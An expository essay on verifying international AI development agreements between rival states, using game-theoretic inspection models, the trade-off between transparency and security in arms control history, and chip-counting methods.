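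Against such an opponent, a procedure needs only a high enough "deterrence factor", the minimum probability that it exposes any attempt to cheat. In the basic method, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens and checks one at random before using the remaining copy. If the first party has tampered with one copy, it has an even chance of being caught. With ten copies, the chance rises to nine in ten. By the same pattern, 99 in 100 would take a hundred copies, so each further step towards certainty requires more additional copies than the last.

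Aumann and Lindell point out that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating, and an opponent who takes the risk may get everything it wanted. They also had to define the deterrence factor per attempt to cheat, because an opponent who cheats one time in a hundred can be caught at most 1 per cent of the time overall, however good the check is. Similarly, if inspectors of AI development find nothing for ten years, it may mean that nobody cheated, or that somebody cheated once and got away with it.

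Being caught must also have consequences for the cheater. In the original method, the victim knows that the other party cheated but cannot prove it to others. *Calling out cheaters* extends the method so that the victim also receives a certificate it can publish, which would persuade a judge. A state that accuses a rival of breaking an AI agreement would need similar evidence if it wanted allies to join its response.

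The deterrence factor also doesn't account for when a violation is detected. A company worried about its reputation may fear exposure at any time, but a state may no longer mind being caught once it has overtaken its rival.

### A pause between two rivals

A breakout is a secret advance meant to gain a lead before others can respond. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which a response comes too late. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an inspection game around that window. Two countries consider pausing their most advanced AI development while continuing safety research. One of them, the leader, is six months ahead of the follower. Each can keep to the pause or secretly go on, with these payoffs:

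| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The numbers come from this calculation. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out unanswered and takes it all. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint therefore gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout gives 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. A race gives 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, and a country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

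Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Advancing yields 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance, and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would have gotten if both had held back.

Monitoring changes this if it produces a finding in time. The country that kept its promise can then restart its own programme, and it will, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The violator's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0. Gan assumes that findings about a breakout arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that none arrives during a window of w months is e^(−mw), so a breakout is worth on average

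3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) = 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

A country has no reason to break out if this is at most 2.5, the value of complying. That requires 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, or

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

A follower that breaks out takes 12 months to catch up with the leader, even though it starts only six months behind. In the model, 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this supply runs out as the follower closes in on a leader that has stopped. With a 12-month window, the required rate is 0.0319 findings a month, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. Monitoring at this rate would take about 31 months on average to produce a finding.

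### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring at that level can deter cheating, but it does little to stop a government that isn't deterred, perhaps because it underrates the inspectors or wants dominance more than is assumed in the model. The margin is also thin, because at 32 per cent a country is exactly indifferent between complying and cheating. If an unanswered breakout were worth 3.5 instead of 3.2, the required chance of detection would rise to 40 per cent.

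Prevention is a much more demanding standard than deterrence. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, monitoring would have to produce ln(10)/12 = 0.192 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence.

The two countries would not pay for that. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each of them 27 times the monthly rate of findings, and each gains 1.5 from an agreement (2.5 instead of 1.0). Neither will spend more than it gains, so the rate cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. Even at that maximum, monitoring would catch a breakout within 12 months only 49 per cent of the time. Preventing most breakouts would require much cheaper monitoring or a much larger gain from the agreement.

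A designer should therefore state which standard an arrangement is supposed to meet. Deterrence may be enough for a rule that a company could break for a modest commercial advantage and that a regulator could enforce afterwards. For a breach that nobody could reverse, a 68 per cent chance that an attempt would succeed is alarming, even if an attempt is very unlikely.

### Why support for the agreement runs out

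Dividing 0.383 by the ceiling of 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a breakout would succeed in less time than that, the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth.

The follower's window starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply perfectly. They stop training better models but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research speeds up less than compute does, so a secret programme's research capacity doubles every year. A breakout launched later in the pause starts from the same model but has more chips, so it takes less time to catch up.

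| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so the agreement is still worth having at month 18 but not at month 24. Support ends at month 18.9, when the window passes 6.89 months. Nothing visible happens on that date. The leader is as far ahead as on the first day, and neither side has broken a promise.

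An arrangement that promises detection within a fixed time can fail for the same reason. Suppose the parties agree at the outset that detection within a year is good enough. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up 8.61 months after breaking out.

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long a country takes to restart its own programme after a finding.

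| Cost of monitoring | Critical window (months) | Support ends, immediate restart | Support ends, restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 | Month 31.8 | Month 25.4 |
| As in the example | 6.89 | Month 18.9 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 | Never begins | Never begins |

Halving the cost raises the ceiling to 0.111 findings a month, so the countries can afford to deter a much faster breakout. Support then lasts through month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, the scheduled end of the pause comes before a breakout could succeed, and the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start, because the critical window of 13.79 months is longer than the 12 months available on the first day. Research that makes inspection cheaper can therefore determine whether an agreement is possible.

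How fast chips accumulate matters about as much. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, support would end at month 10.9. A pause on training would presumably last longer if it also slowed chip purchases, but inspectors would then have a second promise to check. Gan proposes a different extension, in which both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. In the example, this cuts the risk under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 per cent, so complying becomes more attractive and support lasts until month 25.5.

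Inspectors have less time to detect a violation when rivals are closely matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too expensive at the example's cost but affordable at half that cost. Between countries of equal ability, a breakout puts the violator ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a violator needs the equivalent of 12 months' full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, support for the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, there is no support even at the start.

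These durations are short compared with the plans they are meant to inform. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as the main example, would have the United States and China pause for five years.

### How much rests on the payoffs

Month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last, because the dates depend on illustrative payoffs. Gan notes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The reliable result is that compute growth shortens the window, and a shorter window calls for more monitoring.

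Several simplifications in the model probably make agreement look easier than it would be. The model treats every finding as public and truthful, so inspectors never raise a false alarm and the accused cannot plausibly deny a true one. It counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors see sensitive sites. Even with affordable monitoring, both countries will still race if each expects the other to. The model's single round of decisions may instead make agreement look harder, because countries that expect to renew an agreement many times may have more reason to keep it.

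In the model, being overtaken also counts as a defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower therefore gains from breaking out only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before either side builds such AI.

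A simpler model gives a different threshold. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on AI chips with a built-in processor able to prove how the chip has been used. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. They suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating first is then unattractive as long as

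1.5 × 0.9 × (the first cheater's chance of winning) < 1,

that is, as long as the first cheater wins less than 74 per cent of the time. They think monitoring could plausibly be fast enough to keep the chance below that. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent, barely better than a coin toss.

The two models can be roughly compared by assuming that a violator wins half the time if inspectors catch it in time and always wins if they do not. Under Aarne and Petrie's assumptions, the chance of timely detection must then be 52 per cent when winning is worth 1.5 and 89 per cent when it is worth 2, compared with 32 per cent in Gan's example. Modest disagreements about what governments want can therefore greatly change how likely detection has to be.

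Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. Gan's example would fit that view if a lone breakout carried a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 20. Breaking out would then be worth no more than mutual restraint, and no monitoring would be needed to deter it. Each side would still want reassurance that the other saw the danger in the same way. But a government that privately rates the risk at 20 per cent has a reason to say 34, because a rival that believes it will ask for fewer inspectors. It therefore seems safer to set the detection rate for a government that is more tempted to break out than it admits.

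Greater danger always helps deter cheating in Aarne and Petrie's model, but not always in Gan's. In Aarne and Petrie's, if winning is worth 1.5 and a race has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe, nobody gains by cheating even without inspectors. Gan also runs the game with the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, in which racing from the start ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At those risks, the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and support for the agreement ends at month 10.4.

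The difference comes from how each model treats defeat. Aarne and Petrie count losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, so the losing side has nothing to fear from racing. They concede this is unrealistic, since states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Gan's treatment of defeat is more convincing. Monitoring deters only if the country that receives the finding is willing to act on it.

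### The weakest link

All these calculations use a single detection rate, but a real agreement has several parts that somebody could break. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four tasks. To verify what a party has declared, inspectors check that its models and their outputs came from the workloads it reported, and that its models, data and code have the required properties, for example by confirming test results. To detect what it has not declared, they check that it has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

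Every task has to succeed, so the regime is only as strong as its weakest link. A violator chooses the part least likely to catch it. Suppose the four tasks would catch a violation with probabilities of 90, 90, 80 and 20 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, but a well-informed violator faces only a 20 per cent chance of being caught, which is lower even than the 32 per cent in Gan's example. Raising one of the 90s to 99 would not change that. Extra money should go to the weakest task until another becomes weaker.

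This affects how much strong inspections at known sites should reassure us. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them about their work and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That may well be true at inspected sites, but better inspections there also make undeclared sites more attractive. Watching from a distance is harder. Some strategists hope that states can deter each other from racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by threatening to sabotage any rival that gets close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that this requires more reliable monitoring of a rival's progress than its supporters admit.

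A single check can also be strong against one violation and useless against another. Aarne and Petrie suggest randomly selecting one in every thousand finished chips for detailed examination. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). That is well above Gan's threshold for a violation that needs many chips, such as a large secret training run. But extracting a powerful model from the protected system might take only one compromised chip, which the sample would include 0.1 per cent of the time. The designer therefore needs a separate detection rate for each kind of violation. Each kind also needs its own response window, because building a secret data centre takes longer than copying a file.

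Several independent checks on the same task can make up for the weakness of any one. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical (security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use) and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). If three layers each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden data centre, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 49 per cent.

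But layers sometimes fail for the same reason. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both work badly when few people know the secret and those few are loyal, so adding interviews to a whistleblower programme may gain little in the cases that matter most. The technical layers fail for different reasons, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, so an agreement signed soon would depend mainly on them, though nobody knows their detection rates.

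## Deciding how much inspectors may see

Inspectors usually have to see more to have a better chance of detecting a violation, and some of what they see has nothing to do with the agreement. Someone who enters a data centre to count chips may also notice how the operator cools them, how many machines are broken, and where the building would be easiest to attack. These details are collateral information, which is anything a verifier learns beyond whether the claim is true. Collateral information can shift the balance of power between rival states, so a government may refuse inspection even if it intends to comply.

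### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, despite the high cost of arming, because the access inspectors need would also help an enemy. The usual explanation is that each state fears the others will cheat in secret. They consider this incomplete because a state could end the others' fear by giving inspectors enough access.

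Their model has a monitoring state, A, and a state that might arm, B. In each round A either takes a costly step against B, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or offers to settle their dispute. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and may then invest secretly in arms, with some chance of success. In the next round A may see a sign of the investment, and is more likely to if B is open. But if B is open, A may also do better in a conflict, because it has learned where B is weak.

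In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers better settlements in return. Under the transparency requirement, the chance of detection must be high enough that B would lose by cheating. This requirement is stricter the faster B could arm and the more it would gain by arming. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep its word. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no deal is possible.

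The requirements can clash, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 6 to A, and that breaking it is worth 4 if A has learned nothing from inspections. For each 10 percentage points added to the chance of detection, inspections reveal enough about B to add 0.5 to the value of breaking the deal. At 40 per cent, keeping and breaking the deal are worth the same to A, so B cannot safely allow more. That limit allows the 32 per cent that deterred a breakout in Gan's example, but not the 90 per cent that would prevent most breakouts. To make 90 per cent safe, inspections would have to reveal less than half as much for the same chance of detection.

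If inspections leak nothing useful, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so the deal would not weaken A. Reducing leakage can therefore help an agreement as much as improving detection. The result assumes that inspections cost little compared with an arms race, but in Gan's example, the cost of monitoring largely determined how long support lasted.

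The model represents openness as a single number, but negotiators can bargain over several aspects of it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studied 31 arms control agreements, scores the intensity of verification on six variables, including the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of access, whether inspectors are independent, and whether inspections are automatic. Two agreements could offer the same chance of detection but expose very different secrets.

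### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but they could not get it from outside the country. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards it concealed most of its biological programme, which came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Proof therefore required very intrusive inspections, including visits to Saddam's palaces and interviews with the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes.

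That office also protected Saddam, while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. American officials, largely unaware of the regime's fear, took its refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

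Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to establish, since some in Washington may have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. But the case does show how an innocent party can look guilty when it is protecting a different secret.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new battleship without inspecting dockyards. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this problem. The Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after 1918, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it worked.

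Britain itself refused similar inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A state can have as much reason to hide weakness as strength, so one whose AI programme is further behind than its rivals think may also resist inspection.

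A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Only underground tests needed inspectors, because seismometers could not always tell them from earthquakes, and the treaty signed that year left them out. An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missile silos.

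The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the most encouraging of these cases. The missiles it covered sat on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. In the first round of talks (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round, it asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides accepted that some violations might go undetected.

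According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They chose the cases for variety, so the figure shows that the trade-off has mattered in very large arms races, but it does not measure what share of failed agreements the trade-off explains.

### Where AI data centres fall

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises their answer, which depends on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, each inspection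 is likely to expose something unrelated to the agreement. Control is therefore hardest for technologies with low distinguishability and high integration.

Daley illustrates the extremes with missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and has little civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable commercial processes. Other technologies are easy to inspect in one respect and difficult in another. Civilian and military nuclear work can look alike, but it takes place at relatively few sites, so states have accepted intensive inspections there. A warship is easy to recognise, but its dockyard may contain many other secrets.

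A large AI data centre is hard to hide, like the silo, but it can serve more than one purpose, like the fermenter. The same machines may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the run. Daley points out that these would also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work.

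How much inspectors need to see depends on the claim they are checking. They can check "This site has no more than 50,000 chips" without learning what the chips do, because chips can be distinguished from other objects. "These chips did no forbidden research" is harder to check because forbidden and permitted workloads look alike and are spread through the economy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a judgment by Heim and colleagues that detailed checks on workloads, using sealed areas inside the chips, are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". It adds that the technology is getting closer. Until it arrives, rules on how chips may be used will be the hardest to verify.

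Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they make an exception for projects to build superintelligence. Unlike most civilian AI, such a project would need the largest data centres, and no economy would yet depend on the result. States could also keep the training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would come across fewer secrets. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

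The exception seems too generous for today's companies, which train new models and serve customers from the same fleet. A rule could require them to do the two on separate sites, though this would be less efficient. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea from the interwar period, when the powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to verify than a ban on tanks, but it would have badly harmed their economies. Separating data centres would do far less harm.

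### Why better sensors can mean better spying

Better instruments could detect more cheating with fewer inspectors, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether they make agreements easier depends on what else they collect. Tools that work from outside a country, such as satellites, do make agreements easier. States would use them to spy on each other anyway, so an agreement that relies on them creates little new danger. A government can also publish commercial satellite pictures as evidence without revealing its own intelligence methods.

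For tools that need the inspected state's permission, the important property is instead demonstrable control, which means that the parties can limit what a tool collects and prove that the limit holds. A human inspector offers little of this. The host can decide where she goes and how long she stays, and can confiscate her notes, but it cannot stop her from looking around or find out what she remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution offers much more control.

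The inspecting side may also find it hard to prove that a sensor collects only what the parties agreed to. Doing so may require explaining how the sensor works, and the newest sensors are often secret. An older, well-understood sensor may therefore be more acceptable than a better one.

AI does badly by this standard when states use it as a monitoring tool. Vaynman expects it to speed up the analysis of evidence but make agreements less likely overall, because the algorithms are secret and nobody can be sure what they will infer from a given dataset. Vaynman rates the other three technologies compared (small satellites, drones and 3D printing) as better or mixed. The assessment dates from 2021, and AI systems in 2026 can infer far more from scattered clues, which strengthens this concern about what AI might infer.

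Better technology also helps the inspected side conceal things. Agreements become harder to reach if the technology helps hide violations, because the inspector then needs more access, but easier if it helps hide unrelated secrets. Vaynman expects most innovations to do both, so their net effect is hard to predict.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI these problems make one another worse. He imagines a demanding agreement in which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. The agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was doing, and both could continue developing AI.

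Even a narrow record could reveal much over time. A series of reports on total chip use may show how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and gaps may show how often its machines fail. A rival could combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and publications, and store everything until it had better AI to analyse it. The inspected state must therefore judge each disclosure by what future systems might extract from it.

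A state that fears leaking sensitive information restricts the data it provides. The other side is then less sure that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which renews the fear of leaks. Better analysis can reduce the doubt, but it also lets a rival infer more, so a stronger monitoring system may make an agreement harder to reach.

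The loop benefits those who never wanted an agreement, since they can present every remaining doubt as a reason to reject it. Daley argues from history rather than measurement, and the missile talks of the 1980s suggest that the loop can also run backwards. The United States asked for less access, the Soviet Union then accepted more than it ever had before, and the remaining doubt did not stop the treaty.

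### Filterability and minimal disclosure

Daley proposes "filterability" as the remedy. A monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the missile factory roughly met the first requirement. For AI, the technical body would have to state what each mechanism can reveal, test how much leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines several sources, and limit how long it keeps data. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this can be done against a determined state. Filterability also does not limit what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

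Not every proposal for an AI treaty filters information. Under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China each run their own effort to verify compliance, and the treaty's technical body gives them what it learns, unfiltered, to support those efforts. Analysts outside the body could then spot violations that it had missed. But a state that admitted the body's inspectors would have to consider what a foreign government might learn from their findings. The draft also cites a rule that favors confidentiality, which requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets".

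An independent inspectorate could see everything and report only whether a state complied. Coe and Vaynman note that in principle this removes the trade-off. In practice, both sides must believe that the inspectors are impartial and that no intelligence service has infiltrated them, and after Iraq such trust would be hard to win. Pairs of rival states have rarely tried this approach. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other.

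Computers can filter what inspectors see without retaining the underlying information. Researchers working on minimal disclosure look for the least information that will settle a claim. Daley cites recent work that measures and reduces the information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that success in those tasks is little evidence of how a whole regime would fare against a hostile state. Zero-knowledge proofs, a well-known tool, show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. However, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points to limits on how efficiently anyone can check some AI computations, even with no privacy requirement.

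*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a more practical method, in which an AI auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. The verifier can send the auditor up to an agreed number of questions about the confidential material, and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" in response to each. The auditor records every answer in a log that nobody can later alter without detection.

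A verifier who chooses questions well can learn a lot from short answers. Ten questions with four possible answers each could in principle distinguish more than a million cases (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576), which would be more than enough to find out which of several designs a laboratory uses. The parties would therefore have to agree on which subjects the verifier may ask about, as well as on the number of questions.

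When inspectors see less, the inspected party can also choose more freely what to show them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer proves that its software passed a particular audit, while the verifier learns almost nothing beyond the audit's public settings and the verdict. But the developer may run many audits and present only the favourable ones. If a bad system had a 5 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent audits, it would have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one. A verifier could guard against this by requiring developers to register each audit before they run it, though developers would then reveal slightly more.

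### When knowledge of a rival makes a race more dangerous

Filtering protects the inspected party and may also protect everyone else. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that a race to build powerful AI can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other.

In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is then the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Take two teams that consider losing to the other as bad as a disaster, and let capabilities be spread evenly from 0 to some maximum, M. The model then has these solutions, with safety never going above 1:

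- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of M/2.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses half of that capability as its safety level.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead.

The last solution holds because, if the leader chose a level of safety greater than its lead, the rival could win by being somewhat less safe than the leader, and would prefer that to losing. These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

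| Maximum capability (M) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that doesn't know where it stands in the race only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety a little, whereas one that knows it is just ahead or just behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up to win.

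But disclosure doesn't always increase the danger. Suppose M is 1 and a team with a capability of 0.8 knows only its own capability. It chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it learns that its rival is at 0.7, it cuts safety to 0.1, but if it learns that its rival is at 0.2, it raises safety to 0.6. The effect also depends on how hostile the teams are. If losing were only half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster at M = 1 would be 56 per cent when each team knew only its own capability and 42 per cent when both capabilities were public.

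Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager find the same two opposing effects in a more general model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they discover that they are close. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

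The worry applies most directly to an agreement like Daley's, under which development continues while each side watches the other. If the United States and China turned out to be nearly level, regular reports on each other's training runs could push both to take more risks. This is a reason for reports to confirm that a run was declared without describing how it went. The worry is weaker for an agreement that stops the race, at least as long as it holds, because neither side can then get ahead by cutting safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include such an agreement.

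### Whether the stakes justify more disclosure

Katzke and Futerman think that states should accept a relatively high risk of leaks, because a race to superintelligence could bring war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy in the country that wins. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the other state is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. Even very imperfect verification could give a state that much confidence.

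The conclusion depends on the payoffs. In Gan's example, a state did better by breaking out unanswered than under mutual restraint, so it would comply only if it feared detection. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which trust fails. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if the United States does not at 20 per cent. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds its own. Monitoring that brought the second figure below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, which might well justify revealing some secrets.

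High stakes also make the secrets more valuable. If a small lead in superintelligence would be decisive, a stolen training method could give the rival that lead, so the inspected state has more reason to keep inspectors out. The argument for accepting more disclosure is therefore strongest for facts that would not help a rival catch up, such as the number of chips at a site or the power it draws. Katzke and Futerman note that satellites can already detect the construction of a massive data centre, so a state that admits to having one gives little away. The argument is weakest for code and training data, which an inspector would most want to see to check what the chips are doing.

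## Counting chips and searching for undeclared data centres

The number of chips at a site is one of the less sensitive facts a state can reveal, and most plans for verifying an AI agreement start with it. Scher and Thiergart set out a procedure that needs no new technology. Each country declares where its AI chips are, and a registry records who owns them. Inspectors visit the declared sites and count the chips, while intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites. Before the visits, a verifier can also compare the declared total with what the factories produced and sold.

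The procedure tracks chips rather than buildings. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to house AI chips, and developers may learn to train one model across many sites, so that no single building stands out. But nearly all advanced AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, where inspectors could count them before they are shipped.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and groups them by whose cooperation they need. Five need little or none from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Arms controllers call these national technical means. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's permission. Location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips need rules that bind the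 manufacturers. The table below adapts the paper's list and adds national intelligence and staff interviews.

| Source | What it can show | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspections | How many chips a plant produced | The state where the plant stands |
| Customs records | Chips and servers that crossed a border | Nobody's for published totals, the transit state's for single shipments |
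| Payment records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Nobody's, if the banks involved report to the verifier's government |
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling equipment, waste heat | Nobody's |
| Electricity use | Roughly how much computing a site could do | The operator's for meters on site |
| Data centre inspections | Number and type of chips | The inspected party's |
| National intelligence | Secret purchases, sites and plans | Nobody's |
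| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider knows | Nobody's, though a state can obstruct them |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | The inspected party's |
| Location checks on chips | The rough position of a working chip | The manufacturer's, and the owner's for existing chips |

### The declaration and the records behind it

The parties have to agree on what counts as an AI chip before they declare any. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in American export controls, which depends on a chip's performance and on whether its maker markets it for data centres. The parties also have to agree on a minimum size for the sites that must be declared. Exempting sites with 5,000 chips would leave a serious gap if several of them could jointly carry out a large training run.

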